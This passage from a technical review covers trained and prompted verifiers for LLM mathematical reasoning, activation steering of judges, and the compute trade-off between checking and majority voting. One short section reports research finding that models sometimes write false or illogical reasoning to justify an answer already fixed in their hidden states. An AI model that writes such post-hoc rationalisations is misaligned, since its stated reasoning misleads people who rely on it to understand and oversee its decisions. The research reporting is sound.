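and the 14-billion model correctly noticed that one step multiplied out an equation wrongly. It concluded that the solution was flawed from there on, which was all it needed for a No. Instead of stopping, it solved the problem itself and got the right answer, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. Then it made a mistake in a numerical estimate, which came out at 2.414, and went around in circles trying to reconcile the two numbers.

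Other checks finished but were too lenient. The same model raised doubts about several steps of a geometry solution, wrote that the reasoning felt rushed, and still accepted the solution "with some reservations". Changing a few words in the prompt could also move F1 by 3 to 4 points.

### A thousand filtered checks

Khalifa and colleagues remedied this with surprisingly little training. They took solutions whose steps had human labels, collected by Lightman and colleagues, and had QwQ write several checks of each solution. They kept a check only if it gave a readable label for every step, agreed with the human label on every step, and was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, about half of which were of flawed solutions. These checks contain about 8,000 step labels and average about 1,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning QwQ on them took 4.5 hours on a single GPU. They call the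 finished verifiers ThinkPRM.

This recipe changes several things about the judge at once. The training examples all have the right form and end in time, the balance between correct and flawed solutions affects how strict the judge becomes, and the step labels reward finding real errors. A higher score after training therefore doesn't show which of these changes produced it.

The missing verdicts allow a rough separation. Suppose that a share $u$ of the checks has no usable verdict, that these count as errors, and that they are equally common for correct and wrong solutions. Then both success rates shrink by the factor $1-u$, and so does their harmonic mean. Dividing the score by $1-u$ estimates how well the judge would do if it always finished and its unfinished checks were as good as the others. The last column of this table, for the OlympiadBench problems, does this:

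| Judge | F1 | No usable verdict | F1 corrected for missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, prompted | 5.0 | 51.4% | 10 |
| 1.5 billion, trained | 76.3 | 1.4% | 77 |
| 7 billion, prompted | 44.8 | 18.2% | 55 |
| 7 billion, trained | 73.4 | 1.1% | 74 |
| 14 billion, prompted | 72.8 | 13.3% | 84 |
| 14 billion, prompted to find the first wrong step | 77.7 | 17.0% | 94 |
| 14 billion, trained | 87.3 | 2.3% | 89 |
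| QwQ (32 billion), prompted | 50.6 | 7.9% | 55 |
| QwQ, prompted to find the first wrong step | 65.4 | 18.3% | 80 |
| QwQ, trained | 73.1 | 15.1% | 86 |

The correction is probably too generous, because a judge is more likely to run on when the solution is hard to check. It is also approximate, because Khalifa and colleagues seem to use a different F1 from the harmonic mean of the two success rates. They report 39.1 for random guessing on these problems, while a coin toss would get 50 on that harmonic mean. Their scores therefore aren't comparable to the *ProcessBench* scores given earlier.

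Most of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain could come from finishing its answers more often. Training raised its score by 14.5 points, but the trained and untrained models' corrected scores differ by only about 5 points. With the prompt that asks for the first wrong step, the untrained model has the higher corrected score.

With QwQ, by contrast, more checks lacked a verdict after training than before. Khalifa and colleagues trained it by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and they expect that full training would fix the missing verdicts. QwQ's gain of 22.5 points must therefore come from something else. But asking untrained QwQ for the first wrong step before the verdict already produced about two-thirds of that gain.

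With a third prompt, which asks for a label on every step, QwQ scored only 40.1, about the level of random guessing. QwQ had written the training checks using this same prompt, so it improved by training on its own checks after a filter had removed the bad ones. It could write good checks before training, but not reliably.

The smallest model improved by over 70 points both on these problems and on those from Omni-MATH. Missing verdicts explain little of this gain. Even after correcting for them, its score before training was far below random guessing, probably because nearly all of its usable verdicts were the same. After training, it scored slightly higher than the 7-billion model and QwQ. Training on a thousand checks is unlikely to have taught it more mathematics than a model twenty times its size knows, so at this level the score seems to depend more on behaving like a checker than on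 mathematical ability.

### Signs of more than good form

Training teaches a judge more than form and length, because it also matters whether the reasoning in the training checks is right. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model by training one verifier on about 65,000 checks that matched the human label on every step and another on about 128,000 that matched only the correctness of the final answer. The second verifier was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions, despite having nearly twice as many examples.

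They also gave the trained verifier and the prompted judge equal numbers of tokens. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, they made the 14-billion-parameter model continue its check with phrases such as "Let me double check". The trained verifier made better use of the extra tokens, while the prompted judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. With equal tokens, the trained verifier led by 7.2%, so its advantage doesn't come simply from using more computation on each solution. It could still come from stopping at a better point, because a judge that tends to repeat its reasoning will gain little from being told to continue.

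Training on mathematics also helped in other subjects. The trained verifier beat a discriminative verifier at choosing solutions by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions from GPQA, and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The discriminative verifier had learned from all 712,000 step labels in the training set, about ninety times as many as the trained verifier. The lead in physics amounts to only about seven questions, and neither figure measures the gain over a prompted judge. But the training checks contained no physics, so a general way of checking must have carried over. When Khalifa and colleagues trained on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, the verifiers got better at mathematics but somewhat worse in the other subjects.

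### Becoming stricter, with and without training

Prompted judges that finish can differ widely in strictness. On the 888 expert-marked proofs from Kong and colleagues, Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones. In almost all of its false rejections, GPT-5.5 treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as an error.

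Mahdavi and colleagues compared two ways of changing a judge's strictness, prompting and training. Their judge was Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, which they first tested with three prompts. The first was a general instruction to review each step. The second, from the Open Proof Corpus, allowed small slips that would lose a student a point or two out of seven. The third and strictest, from a system for solving olympiad problems, instructed the judge to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified.

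They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The table shows results for the majority verdict out of five on the 204 competition proofs in ProofArena and on the balanced set of solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

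| Judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Proofs: F1 | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18.3% | 99.9% | 30.9 | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Corpus prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2 | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Corpus prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 | 66.3% | 22.7% |

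With the corpus prompt, training raised the judge's F1 on proofs from 37.2 to 68.8, but the untrained judge scored 69.3 with the strict prompt. For every ten correct proofs in the set, the judge with the corpus prompt accepted about 34 wrong ones before training and 8 after. With the strict prompt, the untrained judge accepted about 6, but it also rejected more of the correct proofs.

Training made the judge stricter with the corpus prompt and more lenient with the strict prompt, so that it ended up similarly strict with both. If training had mainly improved the judge's mathematics, results would probably have improved with both prompts.

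The final answers support the same conclusion. After training with the corpus prompt, the judge accepted only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, but its precision rose by just 2 points, less than the variation between runs. Its extra rejections on these problems were barely better than random, since discarding three out of four of the untrained judge's acceptances at random would also leave about 17% of the right answers accepted and keep precision at 60.4%.

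Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mostly recalibrated the judge. They suspect that it learned to detect faults of style, such as missing justifications, and did not get better at following the mathematics. Another of their results fits well with this. They gave the expected final answer to a judge trained with the corpus prompt, and it still rejected 79% of the solutions that reached that answer, so it must have rejected them for some other reason. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a solution to a hard problem can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

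The conclusion applies to one model and one modest training set, which contains the shortcuts described earlier. It is also less clear on a second set of proofs, the 429 in ProofBench. There the trained judge had an F1 of 69.7, compared with 64.3 for the judge given the strict prompt. Their precision was similar (73.7% and 75.8%), but the trained judge accepted 66% of the correct proofs and the prompted judge 56%. Two variations of the strict prompt did only about a point better than the original, so training improved the judge on these proofs more than any of the prompts did.

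Even pure recalibration can be useful, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. On ProofBench, GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 26% of correct proofs with the strict prompt, and its F1 was 41.0, compared with 76.0 with the corpus prompt. A developer needs labelled proofs to discover that a prompt suits a model badly. The trained judge also used fewer tokens, about 5,300 per ProofArena proof, compared with 8,500 for the untrained judge with the strict prompt.

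A demanding prompt also cannot replace ability. Zhou and colleagues prompted two Qwen3 models to recalculate each step and be as critical as possible. On the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*, the 8-billion-parameter model found the first error in 66.8% of flawed solutions, up from 58.4%, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model became more critical without getting much better at finding errors. It found the first error in 18.0% of flawed solutions, up from 14.5%, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 84.2% to 58.4%.

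### Whether recalibration explains the other gains

Qwen3-30B's main problem was that it accepted almost everything. The models that Khalifa and colleagues tested often gave no verdict, so recalibration doesn't describe ThinkPRM very well. In both cases, though, a better prompt produced much of the gain without training, so the ability was already there.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) supports this more directly. It describes a process verifier trained without any correctness labels, which still beat the prompted judge on *ProcessBench* by 8 F1 points on grade-school problems and by 14 on OlympiadBench. Without labels, the improvement had to come from knowledge that the model already had and did not fully use when prompted.

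The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained shows both kinds of change. Rewarding only its verdicts mostly made it stricter and raised its balanced accuracy by only about 2.5 points. The full training recipe raised balanced accuracy by about 15 points and improved its judgments of both valid and flawed proofs. They then made the verifier stricter by accepting a proof only if eight separate checks all accepted it. This raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by just 2 points.

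A gain on both sides is consistent with insight, but the verifier may instead have learned where proofs of the benchmark's problems tend to go wrong, which would help less on new problems. Kong and colleagues had many of the training proofs written for problems in their own benchmark. They kept the 94 test proofs out of training and claim only that the verifier generalizes to unseen proofs.

Yang and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence of insight. Their smallest verifier rejected more flawed proofs after training while accepting about as many correct ones as before. They sorted the 97 flawed proofs in their test by the kind of error:

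| Error | Share of flawed proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Made-up result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The verifier improved as much on made-up results, which can look complete, as on incomplete logic. This suggests that it learned to do more than notice gaps in presentation, but the evidence is weak because only 27 proofs had made-up results.

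On 18 recent competition problems, the trained verifier was also better than the untrained one at choosing among 48 proofs of each problem. Strictness alone explains this improvement less easily than it explains better accuracy, because making a judge uniformly stricter doesn't change how it ranks proofs unless many were tied at the top.

These gains depended on varied training data. When Yang and colleagues left out the proofs produced by their more varied prompting methods, the verifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%, below the untrained model's 71.6%. This also cut the training data by two-thirds, but the number of training steps stayed the same.

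### A tendency that precedes the written check

The evidence so far comes from what judges write, but researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes for every token. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model's final answer can often be read from its hidden states before the model writes any reasoning. Shifting the hidden states in a particular direction changed the answer, and the model then sometimes wrote false or illogical reasoning to support it.

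Zhou and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in checking. In one of their examples, a solution simplifies $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$ instead of $x + 59$. When Qwen3-8B checks the solution, it repeats the calculation, gets the same wrong result, and reports no error. The check looks like a justification for a verdict the model had already reached.

Their method, called VerifySteer, starts from the blank line before each paragraph of a check. They had the model check flawed solutions 16 times each, and kept those on which it sometimes accepted everything and sometimes found the right error. From these checks they collected the hidden states at the blank line just before the model judged the faulty step. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for strictness:

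$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}$$

Both groups of checks concern the same solutions, so the difference reflects how the model was about to judge a step rather than which step it was looking at. To make the model stricter, they add a multiple $\alpha$ of this direction to the hidden state $h$ at each blank line, and rescale the result to its original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}$$

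Steering changes how the model checks a solution as well as its verdict. In the example, the steered model works out $x + 59$ and points to the arithmetic error, which it already had the ability to do. With the best setting, Qwen3-8B accepted 33.3% fewer flawed solutions to the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*. A second direction, built the same way from correct solutions, reduced false rejections by 56.5%. The effect grew smoothly with $\alpha$ and was strongest around layer 22 of 36.

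Pushing every check in the same direction only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, as it reads a solution, to predict whether the solution is correct. They make the model stricter if the classifier predicts that the solution is wrong, and more lenient if it predicts that the solution is right. They make no change at a blank line if its hidden state already points the right way. The judge's own weights stay the same, but the classifier needs thousands of labelled solutions for training, and they tuned some settings separately for different parts of the benchmark.

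With this method, Qwen3-8B's average F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 69.9 with the best prompt to 72.3. The gain was much larger for FARE, the evaluator that Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned from GPT-OSS-20B. These are the results for finding the first wrong step on *Hard2Verify*:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | First error found | Harmonic-mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 90.5% | 19.0% | 31.4 |
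| FARE | 76.2% | 28.5% | 41.5 |
| FARE, majority of eight checks | 87.3% | 28.3% | 42.7 |
| FARE, steered | 81.0% | 37.3% | 51.1 |

Fine-tuning made the judge stricter, so it found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. Voting over eight checks restored most of the lost acceptances but found no more errors, which suggests that the missed errors are systematic. Steering was the only change to FARE that found more errors, and it didn't reduce the acceptance of correct solutions. The percentages suggest that the test has only 42 fully correct solutions, so the rise in acceptance from 76.2% to 81.0% amounts to two solutions. FARE was trained on 2.5 million examples, but its hidden states still contained information about which solutions were wrong that its written checks did not fully use.

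## How much computing a trained verifier saves

A judge that is usually right on its first check uses less computing than one that needs 32 checks to settle on a score, so developers have a practical reason to train a verifier even if training only brings out an ability the model already had. Singhi and colleagues measured the saving by having the same small model check solutions with and without training. They also compared checking with voting, which uses the whole computing budget to generate more solutions, and found voting surprisingly hard to beat.

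### The cost of solutions and checks

A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it writes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Suppose that a solution takes $T_S$ tokens and a check takes $T_V$. A system that writes $S$ solutions and checks each of them $V$ times then performs

$$2P\,(T_S S + T_V S V) = 2P\,T_S \cdot S(1 + \lambda V), \qquad \lambda = \frac{T_V}{T_S}$$

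operations, where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The same model does the solving and the checking, so the factor $2P\,T_S$ is the same for every method and can be dropped. This leaves the cost

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. Voting uses no checks, so a vote over $S$ solutions costs $S$ units.

Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for their trained verifier and to 1 for the prompted judge. The trained verifier was trained on checks written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tend to be longer than the solutions. In one example, a painter charges a dollar per digit to number the houses on a street with 20 houses on each side. The numbers run 4, 10, 16 and so on along one side, and 3, 9, 15 and so on along the other. The proposed solution miscounts the digits, treating 40 as a one-digit number, and gets $61. GPT-4o works out both sequences again, counts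 the numbers with one, two and three digits on each side, and gets $43 + $41 = $84.

With a budget of 272 units, one can check 16 solutions eight times each with the trained verifier, since $16 \times (1 + 2 \times 8) = 272$. The same budget pays for 16 checks of each solution by the prompted judge, since $16 \times (1 + 1 \times 16) = 272$. The prompted judge therefore gives twice as many verdicts for the same computing, and training has to make up for this before it saves anything. The budget can also go toward more solutions with fewer checks of each:

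| Checks of each solution | Solutions with the trained verifier | Solutions with the prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (voting) | 272 | 272 |
| 1 | 90 | 136 |
| 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 32 | 4 | 8 |

The formula leaves out the computing needed to read the problem and the solution before each check. This omission matters less when the system checks the same solution many times, because software can store the result of the first reading and reuse it. The formula also leaves out waiting time. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts computing the same way for Shi and Jin's Heimdall, but also measures waiting time.

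### The same model with and without training

Singhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, as a verifier, following the recipe of Zhang and colleagues. The model wrote four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and GPT-4o, which was given the correct solution, checked each of the four solutions four times. After the usual filtering and balancing, Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights on these checks for three passes. The prompted judge was the same Llama model, given a prompt with two examples.

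Both versions scored the model's solutions to 128 MATH test problems for best-of-N selection. Singhi and colleagues ran the trained verifier with up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks per solution, varying both numbers in powers of two. For each version, they plotted the best-performing combination at each compute budget.

The trained verifier matched the prompted judge with as little as one-sixteenth of the computing, and its best result was better than the prompted judge's best.

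Singhi and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer repeated checks. In most of their experiments, a judge needed at least 32 checks of each solution to give good results, which suggests that single checks are noisy. A judge whose single checks are more reliable needs fewer of them. In the earlier examples, seven verdicts from judge A worked about as well as one from judge B. If A's checks are as long as a solution, generating a solution and checking it seven times takes 8 times as much computing as generating it alone. If B's checks are twice as long as a solution, generating a solution and checking it once takes 3 times as much. B needs a seventh as many verdicts but reduces total computing only 2.7-fold, because its checks are longer and both systems also have to generate the solution.

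Fewer repetitions probably can't explain the whole 16-fold saving. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times with the prompted judge takes 33 units of computing, while generating one and checking it once with the trained verifier takes 3. If the prompted judge also ran at most 32 checks per solution, fewer repetitions could save at most a factor of 11. To save more than that, the trained verifier must also have needed fewer solutions, which is plausible because a better judge is more likely to recognize a correct solution when the pool has only one or two.

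The trained verifier's higher ceiling suggests that training also removed some systematic errors, because repeating a check removes only random ones. But the prompted judge may not have reached its limit with the amounts of computing tested.

### How firm the figure is

The trained verifier was ahead at every budget, so it is fairly safe to say that training saved computing here, but the size of the saving is much less certain. Singhi and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the computing used, and the saving is the horizontal distance between the two curves. Where the curves are nearly flat, a small difference in results corresponds to a large ratio of budgets. For example, if each doubling of the budget adds half a percentage point, a verifier that is two points better, which is two or three problems out of 128, will appear to reduce the computing needed by a factor of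 $2^4 = 16$.

Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several ways of using small models on sets of 150 mathematics questions. The standard error of the difference between two methods was 1.3 to 3.2 points, even though both answered the same questions. The figure "up to 16 times" is the largest gap between the curves, so the saving at a typical budget is smaller.

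The amount of computing also depends on $\lambda$, which Singhi and colleagues took from the maximum lengths they allowed. Solutions and prompted checks could have up to 1,024 tokens and trained checks up to 2,048, but the average lengths may have a different ratio. With eight trained checks per solution, a measured 16-fold saving would become 30-fold if the checks were on average as long as the solutions, and about 8-fold if they were four times as long.

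Another doubt is whether the prompted judge had a good prompt. The prompt printed in the paper contains four solved problems followed by a new problem to solve, with no instruction to check a solution. This is almost certainly a printing mistake, because the text describes a prompt with two examples of how to write checks. But readers can't tell how good the actual prompt was, and Mahdavi and colleagues found that a better prompt could achieve as much as training did. Singhi and colleagues don't report trying other prompts on this model.

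The trained verifier was trained on checks by GPT-4o, a much stronger model that could see the correct solutions. The comparison therefore shows what the small model gains from GPT-4o's checks, but a developer with access to a stronger model could also use it directly as the judge. To calculate the computing this would take, $\lambda$ in the formula is multiplied by the judge's size divided by the solver's. For an 8-billion-parameter solver and a 70-billion-parameter judge whose checks are as long as the solutions, $\lambda$ is 8.75. Sixteen solutions would then take 156 units with one check each and 296 units with two. Singhi and colleagues didn't test whether one or two checks by the larger judge are more useful than eight by the small trained verifier.

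### When training pays for itself

The 16-fold saving counts only the computing used to answer problems and leaves out the cost of training. Let $F$ be the cost of training, and let $C_p$ and $C_t$ be the costs per problem with the prompted judge and with the trained verifier, at settings that solve equally many problems. Training pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{F}{C_p - C_t}$$

problems. A rough estimate for this study shows the scale. The 7,500 training problems with four solutions each required 30,000 solutions, or 30,000 units. Four checks of each make 120,000 checks by GPT-4o before filtering. If each was twice as long as a solution, they add up to 240,000 units of text. But a token from GPT-4o costs more than a token from an 8-billion-parameter model. Assuming 50 times as much, the checks cost 12 million units.

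Fine-tuning on a text takes about three times as much computing as generating it. An example with a solution and its check is about 3 units long, so three passes over it take 27 units. If all 120,000 checks had survived the filter, one training run would have taken 3.2 million units, bringing the total to about 15.3 million, most of it for GPT-4o.

If the trained verifier uses 272 units of computing per problem and the prompted judge needs 16 times as much, or 4,352, the verifier saves 4,080 units per problem. These savings make up for the computing used in training after about 3,700 problems, or about 56,000 if the judge needs only twice as much as the verifier. A company that answers millions of questions would reach either number quickly, but a researcher running one benchmark would not. The count restarts whenever a better model replaces the old one and needs its own training.

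Singhi and colleagues published their two trained verifiers and GPT-4o's checks in a public collection called sc-genrm-scaling, so someone who uses the same models can skip the training and save computing from the first problem.

All of this assumes that the developer would otherwise use a prompted judge. If voting would solve as many problems with less computing than the trained verifier, $C_p$ in the formula must be the computing used for voting instead. The saving per problem is then negative, so using the verifier on more problems will never make up for the computing spent on training it.

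### Checking compared with voting

Earlier studies usually compared a verifier with voting over the same number of solutions. By that standard the trained Llama verifier did very well, needing only a quarter as many solutions to match voting when it checked each one 32 times. But a solution with 32 checks takes 65 units of computing, so the verifier used about 16 times as much computing as the vote.

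Using fewer checks improves this somewhat. When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computing and chose the best combination of solutions and checks at each budget, the trained verifier needed 8 times as much computing as voting to reach the same result. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier eventually did 3.8% better than voting's best result, but it used 128 times as much computing. The largest setting they tried, 256 solutions with 32 checks of each, uses about that many times the computing of a vote over 128 solutions.

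They repeated the comparison with other models and problems. For the larger models they used prompted judges. GPQA was the only test outside mathematics:

| Model and kind of judge | Problems | Computing to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Computing for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost 100% | 256× |
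| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting was better at low budgets in every case, but the gains from verification at high budgets are less certain. The paper doesn't make clear whether the smaller percentages are percentage points or relative improvements. Even if they are percentage points, they amount to about five of 128 problems (3.8%), fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions (2.5%), and less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (2.5%). Still, the direction is the same each time, which is some evidence that the gains are real.

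The two larger models came closest to matching voting with the same amount of computing, although neither had been trained to check reasoning. This fits Singhi and colleagues' view that training helps most with small models, which are worse at following instructions and reasoning. The table doesn't prove this, because its rows also differ in the problems and in the assumed length of a check.

Voting needs little computing because most of its benefit comes from the first few dozen solutions. Suppose a solver gets one problem right half of the time and its wrong answers are all different. A vote over about ten solutions will almost always be right, so checking them would use more computing for hardly any benefit. On a second problem, the solver is right 20% of the time and reaches the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over 272 solutions will return that wrong answer practically every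 time. With the same amount of computing, the trained verifier can check 16 solutions eight times each, and the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct is 97%. If the verifier identifies a correct solution, the system solves a problem that voting would almost always get wrong.

A benchmark contains problems of both kinds. Voting quickly solves those of the first kind and then stops improving, while a verifier uses more computing from the start but can go on to solve some of the second kind. A verifier should therefore help more on hard problems, and it did. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the trained verifier with 32 checks of each solution beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms (for example, solving 52% of problems instead of 40%).

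The AIME result is the most impressive, because the verifier almost doubled the share of problems solved after training only on the easier problems of MATH. But the 2024 exam has only 30 problems, and a small model solves few of them to begin with, so the gain may be only a few problems.

The 16-fold saving and the 8-fold extra computing are therefore compatible. Training greatly reduces the computing needed for checking, but for a small model on MATH, checking still needed more than voting until voting had stopped improving. If both ratios held at the same accuracy, the prompted 8-billion-parameter judge would have needed 128 times as much computing as voting. The paper doesn't report that comparison directly, and the two ratios may come from different parts of the curves.

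### How to divide a budget between solutions and checks

Once a developer has decided to use a verifier, a budget still allows many combinations of solutions and checks. With too few solutions, there may be no correct one to find, and with too few checks, the verifier may not find it. Singhi and colleagues looked for the best balance by running up to 128 solutions and up to 128 checks of each with the trained Llama verifier. For every budget, they picked the number of solutions that solved the most problems, and then fitted a power law to these numbers. They did the same for the number of checks:

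$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, the best number of solutions is therefore $10^{0.57} \approx 3.7$ times as large and the best number of checks per solution $10^{0.39} \approx 2.5$ times as large. The other two models gave similar results:

| Model and kind of judge | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for checks | Effect of ten times the budget |
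|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× solutions, 2.5× checks |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× solutions, 2.1× checks |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× solutions, 2.7× checks |

Singhi and colleagues summarize this by advising developers to increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of checks. This range compares the exponents of the two power laws, which describe how the numbers grow but not their starting values, so it doesn't mean that a system should have 1.5 to 2 times as many solutions as checks.

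The exponents are also not precise to two decimal places. When there are many checks, the total compute is close to $\lambda S V$, so the two exponents for each model should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. A sum of 1.12 can't hold as budgets grow, because the solutions and checks together would soon need more compute than the budget allows.

These rules give every solution the same number of checks, which is wasteful if some are obviously bad. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead use the verdicts so far to choose which solution to check next, and stop checking a solution once there is enough evidence to accept it.

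### Results with newer models

The models in the main comparison date from 2024, and later work suggests that the saving will be different with newer ones. One reason is that newer models often check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the families that Singhi and colleagues trained.

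Lu and colleagues then measured how much a prompted judge could improve a solver's results if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted a solution. With unlimited attempts, the gain is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was minimal when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged their own solutions, and larger when they judged solutions from other model families. Singhi and colleagues always had a model judge its own solutions, so training a newer model in the same way might help less than it did in their tests. It might also help more, since a model that tends to accept its own mistakes has something to learn from training. Lu and colleagues' results don't settle this because they tested no trained verifiers.

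Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, repeated the comparison with voting, using 100 GPQA questions. Their system used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve the questions and judge the solutions, without training it to check reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B first rewrote each solution as a series of small steps, and the judge examined each step. The system then certified the answer or declined to give one. It certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right.

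The system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight solutions at 5,284 tokens each. Gupta and colleagues had the solver write eight solutions and gave an answer only if enough of them agreed. This vote also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Checking scored 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

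Counting the tokens a system reads can also change the comparison a lot. The checking system read 71,628 tokens per question, many more than it wrote. If tokens read count the same as tokens written, the same budget is enough for 19 solutions instead of eight. Voting over 30 solutions, which used 1.57 times as many tokens as the checking system, answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those.

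The comparison is somewhat unfair to checking itself, because this system can spend much of its effort on rewriting. In a separate run with a similar setup, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a technical error failed before any judge saw a step. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test a simple judge that reads the whole solution at once, which would be closer to the judges of Singhi and colleagues.

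Mirzaei compared choosing with voting on the same solutions. Three Qwen2.5 models each wrote eight solutions to each of 150 grade-school problems and 150 MATH problems. Each model then saw all eight of its solutions to a problem in one prompt and picked the one it judged best. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, voting beat choosing by 8.0 points on one set and 11.3 on the other. For the model with 7 billion parameters, voting led by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Choosing also required an additional call to the model, while counting votes takes almost no computing.

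Mirzaei contrasts this with an earlier study in which a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier beat voting, and infers that training is what makes a verifier useful. This inference is reasonable for small models, and the trained Llama verifier's higher ceiling supports it. But Singhi and colleagues showed that a trained verifier can beat voting over the same solutions and still lose to it when both use the same amount of computing.

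Voting doesn't suit programs or proofs, which have no common answer to count. For these, the natural alternative to a trained verifier is a prompted judge, so any computing the verifier saves over the judge is a real saving. But prompted judges can become more efficient without training. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B compare their own solutions in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. The model rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, and a large difference between the ratings counts for more than a small one.

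Comparing all pairs among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons. Singh and colleagues used 16 to 48. They first made sure that every solution was compared with a minimum number of others, then paired solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because comparing a clearly good solution with a clearly bad one reveals little. If each comparison or check is as long as a solution, generating 16 solutions and making 32 comparisons takes as much computing as generating 48 solutions. Generating the same 16 and checking each one separately eight times would take as much as generating 144.

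Singh and colleagues found that models solved more programming and mathematics problems when solutions were compared in pairs than when each was scored separately, with the same total number of solutions and checks. The gain was up to 10% across their tests. However, they counted calls to the model rather than tokens, and the model has to read two solutions for each comparison.

Singh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to both write solutions and compare them. Choosing among several solutions improved its results by 7 to 9% more than it did for models trained only to solve, or trained to solve and to score each solution separately. So training still helped after the switch to comparisons, but they don't report how much computing it would save at equal accuracy.

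## Cheaper ways to check

In the comparisons above, training saved compute mainly because a better judge needs fewer written checks. A single written check can be as long as the solution, so a verifier can save more by writing a shorter check or none at all.

### Scoring a solution in one reading

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues turned a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters into a discriminative verifier, which scores a solution without writing out a check. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single score. For training data, they had ten models each solve 32,000 mathematics problems once and used a program to mark the final answers. They grouped the solutions by problem, discarded the groups that were all right or all wrong, and trained on the remaining 11,420 groups.

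The training compares solutions with each other. If $C$ is the set of correct solutions, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $r_i$ the score of solution $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C||W|} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in W} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[r^2], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

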